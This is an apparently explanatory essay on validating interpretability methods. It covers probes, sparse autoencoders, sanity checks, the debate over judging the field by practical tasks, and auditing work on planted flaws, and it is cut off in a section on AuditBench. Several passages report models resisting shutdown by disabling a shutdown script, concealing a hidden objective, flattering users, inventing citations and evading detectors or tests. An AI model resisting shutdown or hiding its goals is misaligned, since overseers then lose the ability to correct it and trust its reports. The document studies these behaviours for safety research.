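# Whether interpretability and transparency methods can be validated by real-world deployment testing

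## What interpretability methods claim and what it means to validate them

Interpretability methods are techniques for describing what in a machine-learning model or its input produces the model's behaviour. The terms "transparency methods" and "explainable AI" often mean much the same. These methods are needed because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. A developer can therefore measure how often a model is right without knowing why.

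Explanations are often unnecessary. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that postal-code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems run without them, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long study and real use have earned people's trust. The paper traces the demand for explanations to problems that nobody can specify completely. Engineers can't list every scenario in which a partly self-driving car might fail, or every hidden pattern that might make a credit score discriminatory, so people ask to see the system's reasoning and judge that instead.

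But an explanation can be wrong, and acting on a wrong explanation may be worse than having none. Validating an interpretability method means finding out whether people can trust its output, and for what purposes.

### What the methods produce

Suppose a company screens requests to its chat assistant with a classifier, a neural network adapted from a language model that gives each request a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The company blocks every request that scores above 0.5. A programmer types "How do I kill a stuck Python process?" The request scores 0.81, the programmer gets a refusal, and an engineer at the company wants to know why.

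She might begin with the input. *Feature attribution* gives each part of an input (a word, a pixel, a field in a form) a score for how much it contributed to the output. On images the result is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, give the common recipe:

importance of part *j* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*)

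where *f* is the model and *x* the input. If the score drops from 0.81 to 0.14 once the engineer takes out "kill", that word gets 0.67, while "Python" may get something near zero. She now knows which word mattered, but not what the network did with it.

She can also record the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer between request and score. A *probe* is a small classifier that she trains on those numbers to detect some property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, outputs *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and *g* turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a probe for intent to hurt a person returns 0.06 on the Python request. That would be odd and informative, because the classifier blocked the request although its own activations apparently contained the information that nobody was in danger.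 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. It also recommends training the same probe on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require the engineer to decide in advance what to look for. It rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking through the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. On the Python request,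 the engineer might find two strong features, one labelled "command line" and the other "violence towards people".

An *activation reader* describes activations in sentences, without a dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations, which are inserted at placeholder positions in its prompt. The engineer could ask whether the user wants to hurt anyone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which works without a question. One model turns the activations into a short text, a second turns the text back into activations, and both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original. In the notation of *On the Monitorability of Natural Language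 Autoencoders* (2026), training minimises the average of 1 − cos(AR(*z*), *h*), where *h* is the original, *z* the text and AR(*z*) the reconstruction. This expression is zero when the original and reconstruction point in the same direction.

*Steering* changes the model's computation, so it can be used to run experiments. *HARC* (2026) describes a common procedure, which subtracts the average activations over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones to get a direction *v*, then adds a multiple of *v* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. A negative α subtracts the direction. If the engineer builds a direction for violence in the same way, and subtracting it lowers the Python request's score to 0.2, she has evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide, that the direction helped cause the block.

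The company could also replace the network with a model simple enough to read directly, such as a table that gives every word some points and blocks any request scoring above ten. If "kill" is worth eleven points, the table explains why a request containing it was blocked. Few models called "inherently interpretable" are that simple, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the label as a claim that needs evidence. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs words against one another. Researchers had treated attention weights as explanations until several studies cast doubt on that use.

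### Faithful, predictive, useful

Someone who gives the engineer one of these outputs may be claiming that it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what caused the model's output. They may instead be claiming that it lets a person predict what the model will do on new inputs, or only that it helps someone do a job. Barez and colleagues propose separate measures for these claims.

| Claim | For the Python request | A way to measure it |
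|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Kill" really did raise the score | Correlation, over many inputs, between the method's importance scores and the effects of actually intervening |
| Predictive | The engineer can foresee the scores of requests she has not tried | Chance of a correct prediction with the explanation, minus the chance without it |
| Useful | The engineer repairs the fault | Chance of fixing the error with the explanation, minus the chance without it |

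A method can easily be useful without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that shows users a heat map over a text. The map highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking maps more, so they do better at their task, even though none of the maps reflect how the model reached its output. The company's moderators would overturn more wrongful blocks with such a tool, and anyone who judged it by their performance would call it a success. A less contrived example is a probe used as an alarm, which does its job if it catches harmful requests, whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

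Predictions can also be right for the wrong reasons. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, taking their harmful and harmless examples from different datasets. The datasets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and a probe could pick up on that difference. (Sparse autoencoders helped the team spot the flaw, though they detected harmful intent less well than plain linear probes.) Suppose the company's classifier had learned such a formatting cue. An engineer who believed that it blocks requests about weapons would predict its decisions very well while those requests came in that format, but badly once the format changed.

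Faithfulness doesn't guarantee the other properties either. The attribution for the Python request may be correct about "kill" and still leave the engineer unsure how the model will treat "kill the lights", because it explains only one decision. A printout of every weight in the network describes the computation exactly but doesn't help anyone understand it. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, addresses this by measuring how much a tool improves predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs, compared with simply querying the model from outside.

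### Why there is rarely an answer key

Checking the classifier itself is easy in principle. If a person reads the Python request and labels it harmless, the block counts as an error. That label is ground truth, an independently known correct answer. There is normally no such label for the explanation of the block. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook, states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can yield something like it.

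Comparing an attribution with the words that annotators mark as harmful does not test whether the attribution is faithful to the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish what makes a request harmful in the world from what the model responded to, and the annotators mark only the former. If the classifier relies on brackets, a faithful explanation has to point to the brackets, so it will not match the annotators' marks. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness altogether. They argue that people who could judge the explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

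Intervening on the input looks more promising, and for many purposes it is the best test available, but the results can be ambiguous. Deleting "kill" from the request leaves the ungrammatical "How do I a stuck Python process?" The score may have dropped because the word mattered or because the network had never processed such broken input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give this as a reason why true importance is so hard to establish on natural data. Networks also store information redundantly. Removing one copy may leave the output unchanged because the network used another, so a null result does not show that the model did not use the information.

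Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to validate because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a definitive list exists. Given this lack of ground truth, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, test whether SAEs beat simpler tools at a practical task. Activation readers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that nobody can check directly whether a text matches what an activation encodes, so training scores how well the activation can be reconstructed from the text. This is an imperfect proxy, since the texts sometimes contain invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Invented statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than errors like this one, which anyone can check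 against the transcript.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. Because a verdict of "not faithful" is so easy to reach, they would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree and ties every result to the inputs used to measure it.

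### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests by how close they come to real use, and most later work has kept their terms.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal quantity, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had already shown that kind of model to be understandable. The term has since widened. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language models, it covers tests of how accurately an explanation reflects the model, so deleting "kill" and checking how the score changes would count. These tests take few resources to run, and their number has grown. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics, and add that studies of the metrics repeatedly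 find many of them unreliable.

*Human-grounded* evaluation tests people on a simplified task, usually lay people because experts are expensive. Volunteers might see a request with its highlighted words and guess whether the classifier blocked it, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, they would say what change would get the request through. In a cruder version, they choose the better of two explanations, which mostly measures how convincing an explanation is.

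In *application-grounded* evaluation, the people and the task are both real. The company's own moderators review blocked requests with and without the explanations, and the company counts how many wrongful blocks they find. Molnar's example is having radiologists test a program that marks fractures on X-rays. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, namely how much an explanation from a human colleague would have helped. They regard success at this level as strong evidence because the evaluation directly tests what the system is for. This kind of evaluation is also slow and costly, and the 2021 survey found that language researchers seldom attempted it.

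Cheap tests are most useful if they predict the results of expensive ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, which researchers could use to learn which proxies suit which applications. They admitted that filling it would be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. Even a full table would measure only usefulness, and there is disagreement about whether interpretability should be judged that way.

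### From a test set to live traffic

Several of the methods are used as detectors, and three numbers describe how well a detector performs. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful requests that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a million harmless requests a day produce 10,000 of them.

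All three numbers belong to a particular set of inputs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which somebody built or tested a system and the inputs it later meets. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describe the inputs as a mixture of domains:

*P* = Σ *q*<sub>d</sub> *P*<sub>d</sub>

Each *P*<sub>d</sub> stands for the inputs from one domain (a hospital, a country, a group of users) and *q*<sub>d</sub> for that domain's share. A shift may add new domains or change the shares of existing ones. For the company, a new jailbreak (a wording designed to slip past safeguards) is a new domain, while a surge of questions from chemistry students before an exam changes the shares. Accuracy can differ greatly between domains, as with a land-use classifier in the collection that reached 55.3 per cent on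 satellite images of the Americas and 32.8 per cent on those of Africa. Other shifts have little effect, and Koh and colleagues left out several candidate datasets because accuracy barely fell. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) notes that a good test result strongly predicts performance in deployment only if the test data match the deployment data, which they seldom do in real applications.

A change in inputs can make an interpretability method less reliable without harming the model's performance. For example, a classifier might correctly handle a new jailbreak that a probe from last year misses. The model may also change. Barez and colleagues observe that when a system keeps learning after release, the evaluation applies to an earlier version of it.

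How much of this a test can detect depends on where it takes place. In a *realistic test*, the company recreates the conditions of use but nothing depends on the result. For example, it might run last month's requests through the probe or pay moderators to work on a copy of the queue. In a *limited trial*, the company uses the method for real work on a small scale and under supervision, perhaps on 1 per cent of traffic for two weeks. In *full deployment*, the company uses it on everything, and by then people who want to evade it have a reason to study it. Deployment testing, in the broad sense, includes all three.

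Interpretability seems to offer a way past the limits of such tests. A model that gives plausible answers may be relying on an accidental cue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that examining the model's mechanism could reveal this where output tests do not, provided the interpretability methods are reliable, robust and reproducible. This condition raises two questions. The first is whether a method must be shown to work in realistic use before anyone relies on it, or whether laboratory evidence is enough. The second is how far a good result in realistic use extends to situations that nobody foresaw. No test could have included those situations, and even a long record of success proves less about them than one might expect.

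## The argument over judging interpretability by practical use

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that its interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that bear on the safety of future AI systems and measure its progress on concrete tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call for a similar approach across the whole field, though they count better performance and help for users as well as safety. Other researchers fear that this standard would discourage the work most likely to matter in the long run.

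### The case for practical tests

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers easily convince themselves that they have understood a model when they have not.
2. The scores they usually try to improve, such as how closely a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, do not show what a method is good for.
3. Findings from small models and artificial tasks may not hold in the systems people use.
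4. So researchers should trust a method only once it has done some measurable job, better than simpler tools do, in a setting that resembles its intended use.

Google DeepMind's main evidence is its team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged new designs by approximation error, which measures how much worse a model performs when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations. The error fell but never reached zero, and nobody could say what the improvement made possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that are active when a model recognises a name it knows facts about. But they did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge and, for the most part, at classifying unfamiliar kinds of input, so the team cut back its work on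 them. This is one team's judgment of its own work, and nobody knows what it would have learned otherwise. Still, its complaint about approximation error seems right, because an engineer who wants to find wrongful blocks can't tell from a small drop in the error whether she will find more of them.

Comparing interpretability methods only with one another can also flatter them, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Google DeepMind gives an example of how far simple tools can go. Its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers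 read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions came first. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and the model then complied every time. Nobody had to look at an activation. (The same fix did not work everywhere: the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally.)

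There is less evidence that laboratory findings fail to transfer. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies of language models examine how they predict a single next word, whereas people use these models to write long texts. Google DeepMind advises against open-ended exploration in toy models, very small language models and most models with planted flaws, because researchers can too easily end up studying a quirk. Both points are reasons to expect such failures, but neither source reports how many findings from simple settings later failed in realistic ones.

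Supporters also differ on how realistic the task has to be. Google DeepMind asks for a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. It considers a proxy task good if success would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal. The task need not involve a product or a user. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model, and saw that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. So they built a hybrid in which the base model did the writing and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The experiment tested an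 explanation against a measure from outside interpretability, but it was far from a deployment test.

Orgad and colleagues go further towards one. They rate research on two dimensions: *concreteness*, meaning how precisely it specifies an action that somebody could take, and *validation*, meaning how much evidence there is that the action helps. "Attribution could improve moderation" is low on both. "Show moderators the three highest-scoring words beside each blocked request" is concrete, but it remains a hypothesis until the company has tried it. Their checklist asks researchers to

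- define the problem they want to solve,
- name the people who would act on the result,
- propose a specific action,
- carry it out and measure the effect where possible,
- work with large models and data that nobody made up for the purpose, and
- show that the result beats standard tools, holds in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities alone and is useful to its audience.

Few interpretability studies would pass a test of practical use. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

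### Curiosity and unforeseen uses

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the DeepMind essay with a story about lenses. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which had enormous practical value. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through it. The senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, because researchers can take a model apart and inspect every calculation. A commenter under the DeepMind essay made the point more generally by imagining someone asking Newton or Darwin to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and to consider only plans that would pay off within ten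 years.

Interpretability has its own modest example in induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery of induction heads revealed a mechanism that state-space models, a rival family of networks, lacked, and this influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the same discovery with improvements in two other models, H3 and BASED.

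Nobody in the pragmatic camp proposes to stop such work. Orgad and colleagues call it imperative, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Google DeepMind describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Its team expects curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value warrants because researchers enjoy it. The team therefore wants the next researcher to choose something more practical. Another commenter answered the Newton example by pointing out that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. These replies don't refute the objection, since a few discoveries might still be worth more than all the small steps combined. But famous successes are weak evidence for a research policy when nobody has counted the curiosity-driven projects that failed.

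The story about Galileo also changed after publication. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious but had wrestled for years with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised Galileo is rather close to the kind of explorer Google DeepMind recommends, who starts where something important is likely to turn up and later looks for a way to test it. However, the team suggests a limit of two weeks, far less than the years Galileo spent on his questions.

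Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, takes a middle position. Google DeepMind reports that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that, so the remaining disagreement is about when to run the test. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays, and continued for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers had nothing to measure until they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They could then test whether holding the model to a high value along that direction made it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind accepts that this project might have failed if the researchers had chosen a task at the start. It attributes their success partly to good judgement and partly to early access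 to new models, in which there is a lot left to find, and doubts that most researchers have either.

### When the task becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Google DeepMind itself raises this danger. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's written reasoning, could do very well on a benchmark but fail on deliberate, strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the team's change of direction, finds this risk throughout the team's approach, because the harder researchers optimise a task, the more likely the task is to drift from the goal.

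The team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in the task by asking how a method could succeed at it and still fail at the real goal, and by trying the method on different inputs. They should replace the task once it stops tracking the goal. This works for failures that somebody can imagine, but researchers can't compare the task with the goal directly, because the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can examine yet. Dropping practical tasks would not solve the problem either, since researchers also treated approximation error as a target.

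Lindsey usually tests late, which offers some protection because a task that comes up only at the end can't have shaped the work. His team steered a model away from recognising that it was being tested so that they could measure how often it would then misbehave. If they had tuned the steering to raise that number, they would have learned nothing from it.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is more worried about which research survives. Studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting it, yet researchers judge both by the same score. Research therefore continues if it beats simpler tools, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders fail on both understanding and practical use. Nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the autoencoders may invent the model's reasoning,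 which makes them poor monitors. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

The objection is stronger against the checklist, under which every contribution should beat standard tools, than against proxy tasks. Google DeepMind insists on such comparisons mainly for new methods. For insights, it wants a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be correct. The hybrid reasoning model met that requirement without having to beat standard tools.

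### Knowledge that outlasts today's models

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working at any time, like software that someone fixed by changing settings until it ran. Advanced future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and a developer who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know which changes would break it. If this is right, practical success today is the wrong thing to optimise, because it is weak evidence of how a method will work on the systems that people most want to be safe from.

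Gao also argues that internal measures are informative. Researchers can test a *circuit*, a small set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour, by replacing everything outside it with average values and checking whether the behaviour survives. A circuit found in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models they trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

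Tests of this kind answer the complaint about approximation error fairly well, because they check directly whether an explanation is faithful, but they don't show whether anyone can use it. One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that no person could hold a full account of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than practical methods do, the commenter saw little reason not to call it pragmatic too. Another thought the difference was real, because using a detector's output to correct a model encourages the model to evade the detector. A deeper understanding may be harder to evade, but nobody has yet understood a large model well enough to test this.

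### Models that are readable by construction

Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019 to avoid this problem altogether. As Orgad and colleagues summarise her position, researchers should build models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. The argument is that an explanation that agreed with an opaque model on every input could replace the model, and one that disagrees on some inputs will mislead people about those. The table of word points that could replace the company's classifier needs no separate explanation, because people can read it directly.

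Such a table is faithful by construction, but a concept bottleneck model is not. The model first scores an input on concepts that people have chosen, such as "threat" or "software command", and then decides from those scores. Anyone can read the second step, but an ordinary network performs the first. Its "threat" score may respond to a bracket at the end of the prompt, so someone has to test what the score measures.

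Even with the table, someone still has to show that it helps people predict and that it is useful. The engineer can work out the score of any request in front of her, but whether she can foresee which harmless requests the table will block next month depends on her memory for thousands of entries and on what users type. Only an experiment can show whether moderators correct more mistakes with the table than without it. Rudin's proposal therefore removes one of the three burdens of proof, and only for models simple enough to read. Google DeepMind sees some progress on readable models but no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace the largest language models.

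### Known answers or realism

Supporters of realistic tasks acknowledge that the right answer can be hard to establish. Google DeepMind describes two ways to prepare for an AI system that schemes against its developers. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues to find it. The researchers then know the right answer, but the goal is artificial. Or they can look for lies that ordinary models tell in real use, for example about having faked a software test, but then they have to show that a false statement was a lie and not a mistake. The team considers it reasonable to postpone work on lie detectors until better examples turn up.

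A test can be realistic for current models but not for future ones, as an exchange in the essay's comments illustrates. Researchers sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A commenter expected this trick to fail on future models that know about it. Testing it on an ordinary current model would then mislead researchers about future ones, so the commenter suggested training a model to know about the trick and testing on that. One of the essay's authors replied that such a model is fine for testing the one property it was built to have, but doubted that other discoveries made in it would generalise, and preferred a natural example wherever one existed. The commenter largely agreed.

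Galileo's telescope also illustrates the choice, although Bau does not use it this way. When Galileo showed the senators a ship fifty miles away, they could check whether he was right by waiting a few hours. Checks like this gave people a reason to trust the telescope, and he then relied on it to observe Jupiter, where no such check was available.

Most tests of interpretability methods fall somewhere between the ship and the planet:

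| Test | Source of the right answer | Distance from real use |
|---|---|---|
| A planted flaw | The people who planted it | The flaw is artificial and may be unusually easy to find |
| Behaviour that nobody planted | Nobody knows it beforehand; investigators change the suspected cause and watch | The behaviour is real, but usually nothing depends on the result |
| Professionals or robots at work | The outcome of the case or task, which scores the decision and not the explanation | Small, supervised trials |
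| A monitor on live traffic | Labels for a small sample of requests | None |

Tests further down the table are more realistic, but testers are less sure of the right answer. Testing on planted flaws is a sensible place to start, because a failure there is hard to explain away.

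## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

The engineer can also know the right answer in advance by destroying what the model has learned, which takes less work than planting a flaw. If she replaces her classifier's weights with random numbers, nothing it learned is left to explain, so a method that still singles out "kill" was never describing what the classifier had learned.

### Scrambling the model

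Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a routine check. They took an image classifier and a photograph of a bird, and computed saliency maps by several methods. Then they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps each time. They scored how similar each new map was to the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A method passes if the similarity falls sharply as the weights are randomized.

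They also shuffled the labels of some training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, although it could only guess the labels of new images. They point out that if a map stays the same after somebody assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it did not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Plain gradients measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output, and GradCAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model. The results for another method, integrated gradients, show that judging maps by eye is risky. When positive and negative scores were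 treated as different, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, but the bird's outline stayed visible for much longer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the images as well as the method. In a picture of a single bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, so a faithful map is hard to tell from one that only traces outlines. The paper instead used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one.

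A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still work on others, but nobody should use it to debug a model on images like those it failed on. A pass proves less, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights, which would also be true of a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and it found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It collects studies in which feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits all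 produced plausible explanations of random networks. For instance, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on randomised versions of Pythia, a family of language models. In many settings, these autoencoders did about as well as autoencoders for the trained models, both at reconstructing activations and on automatic measures of how interpretable their features were.

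The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random networks of the same design, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If the trained network beats each of 100 random networks, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Beating every one of just 20 random networks is enough to bring *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05.

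They tried this on BERT, a language model, with probes that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn from its labelled examples that "awful" goes with bad reviews. A probe's success on BERT therefore cannot show that training put the information about sentiment in the model's activations. Training the probe on random labels, the control that Barez and colleagues recommend, would not have exposed this problem, because the words do carry information about sentiment.

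Other findings held only in part. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and they did clearly better on the last layers than on those of a random network. But the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer processes it, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Comparing the probe only with guessing would therefore have greatly overstated the later layers' contribution.

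Méloux and colleagues call their own test a low bar, since a method can pass it and still give one of several incompatible explanations. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and another who switches off A finds the same about B. Each has found a sufficient circuit but missed half of the mechanism. To notice this, they need a different intervention, such as forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes to 1, which someone who thought only B mattered would not have predicted.

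### Comparing methods on the same model

Two methods can disagree because each gives only part of the correct answer. But if several methods give very different answers about the same prediction, anyone who used only one of them would be relying on luck to get the right one.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, measured the size of such disagreements in models that predict whether a transcription factor (a protein that helps control genes) will attach to a stretch of DNA. They trained three models on data for five of these proteins, then used five attribution methods to score the importance of every letter in the sequence. They compared the methods in pairs, by rank correlation over the whole sequence and by the overlap between the 20 letters each method ranked highest.

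The average correlation was below 0.4 for every pair, and slightly negative for one. The overlap score is the number of letters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The best pair scored 0.494, or about 13 shared letters out of 20, which is respectable, but most pairs scored lower.

This field also has something like an answer key, because laboratory experiments have established where the proteins attach. For each sequence, the researchers took the stretch with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped the real binding site. On one model, the median overlap for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, was above one half with every method they used. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero.

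Zhou and colleagues suspect that the background caused the methods' errors, since SP1 attaches in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. But the model may be partly at fault. If it responds only to the share of Gs and Cs, a faithful explanation would miss the binding site. The deletion tests fit this explanation, because masking the letters that the methods ranked highest for SP1 and TBP barely changed the prediction, as one would expect if the model relies on the composition of the whole sequence. Either way, a biologist who took the highlighted letters for the binding site would be wrong.

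Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that used interpretability methods in genomics. In the extracted data, 86 per cent of the papers used a single method, most reported between one and three successful examples, and only 2.81 per cent checked an explanation in the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods. These should work in different ways, because related methods may agree without being right. For example, Adebayo and colleagues note that in certain simple networks a version of DeepLIFT, one of the methods in the genomic study, is mathematically equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. Agreement between the two in those networks would not be evidence that either is right.

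### The auditing game

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what that particular model does wrong, which they can't learn from random networks or binding sites. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes an *auditing game*, a blind search for a flaw that another group has trained into a model. A model built for this purpose is called a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. This one was trained to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the automatic grader used in training chat models, and then trained to conceal that objective.

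Four teams looked for the model's hidden objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how successful teams examined which sparse autoencoder features were active. The result shows that investigators with good access can find an objective that the model's builders tried to conceal. It is unclear how much the autoencoders contributed, because the same teams could also search the training data. The same people can't repeat the game with only the weights or only the data, because they now know the answer.

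### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. The 14 behaviours they planted in the language model Llama 3.3 70B include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it, making 56 models in total.

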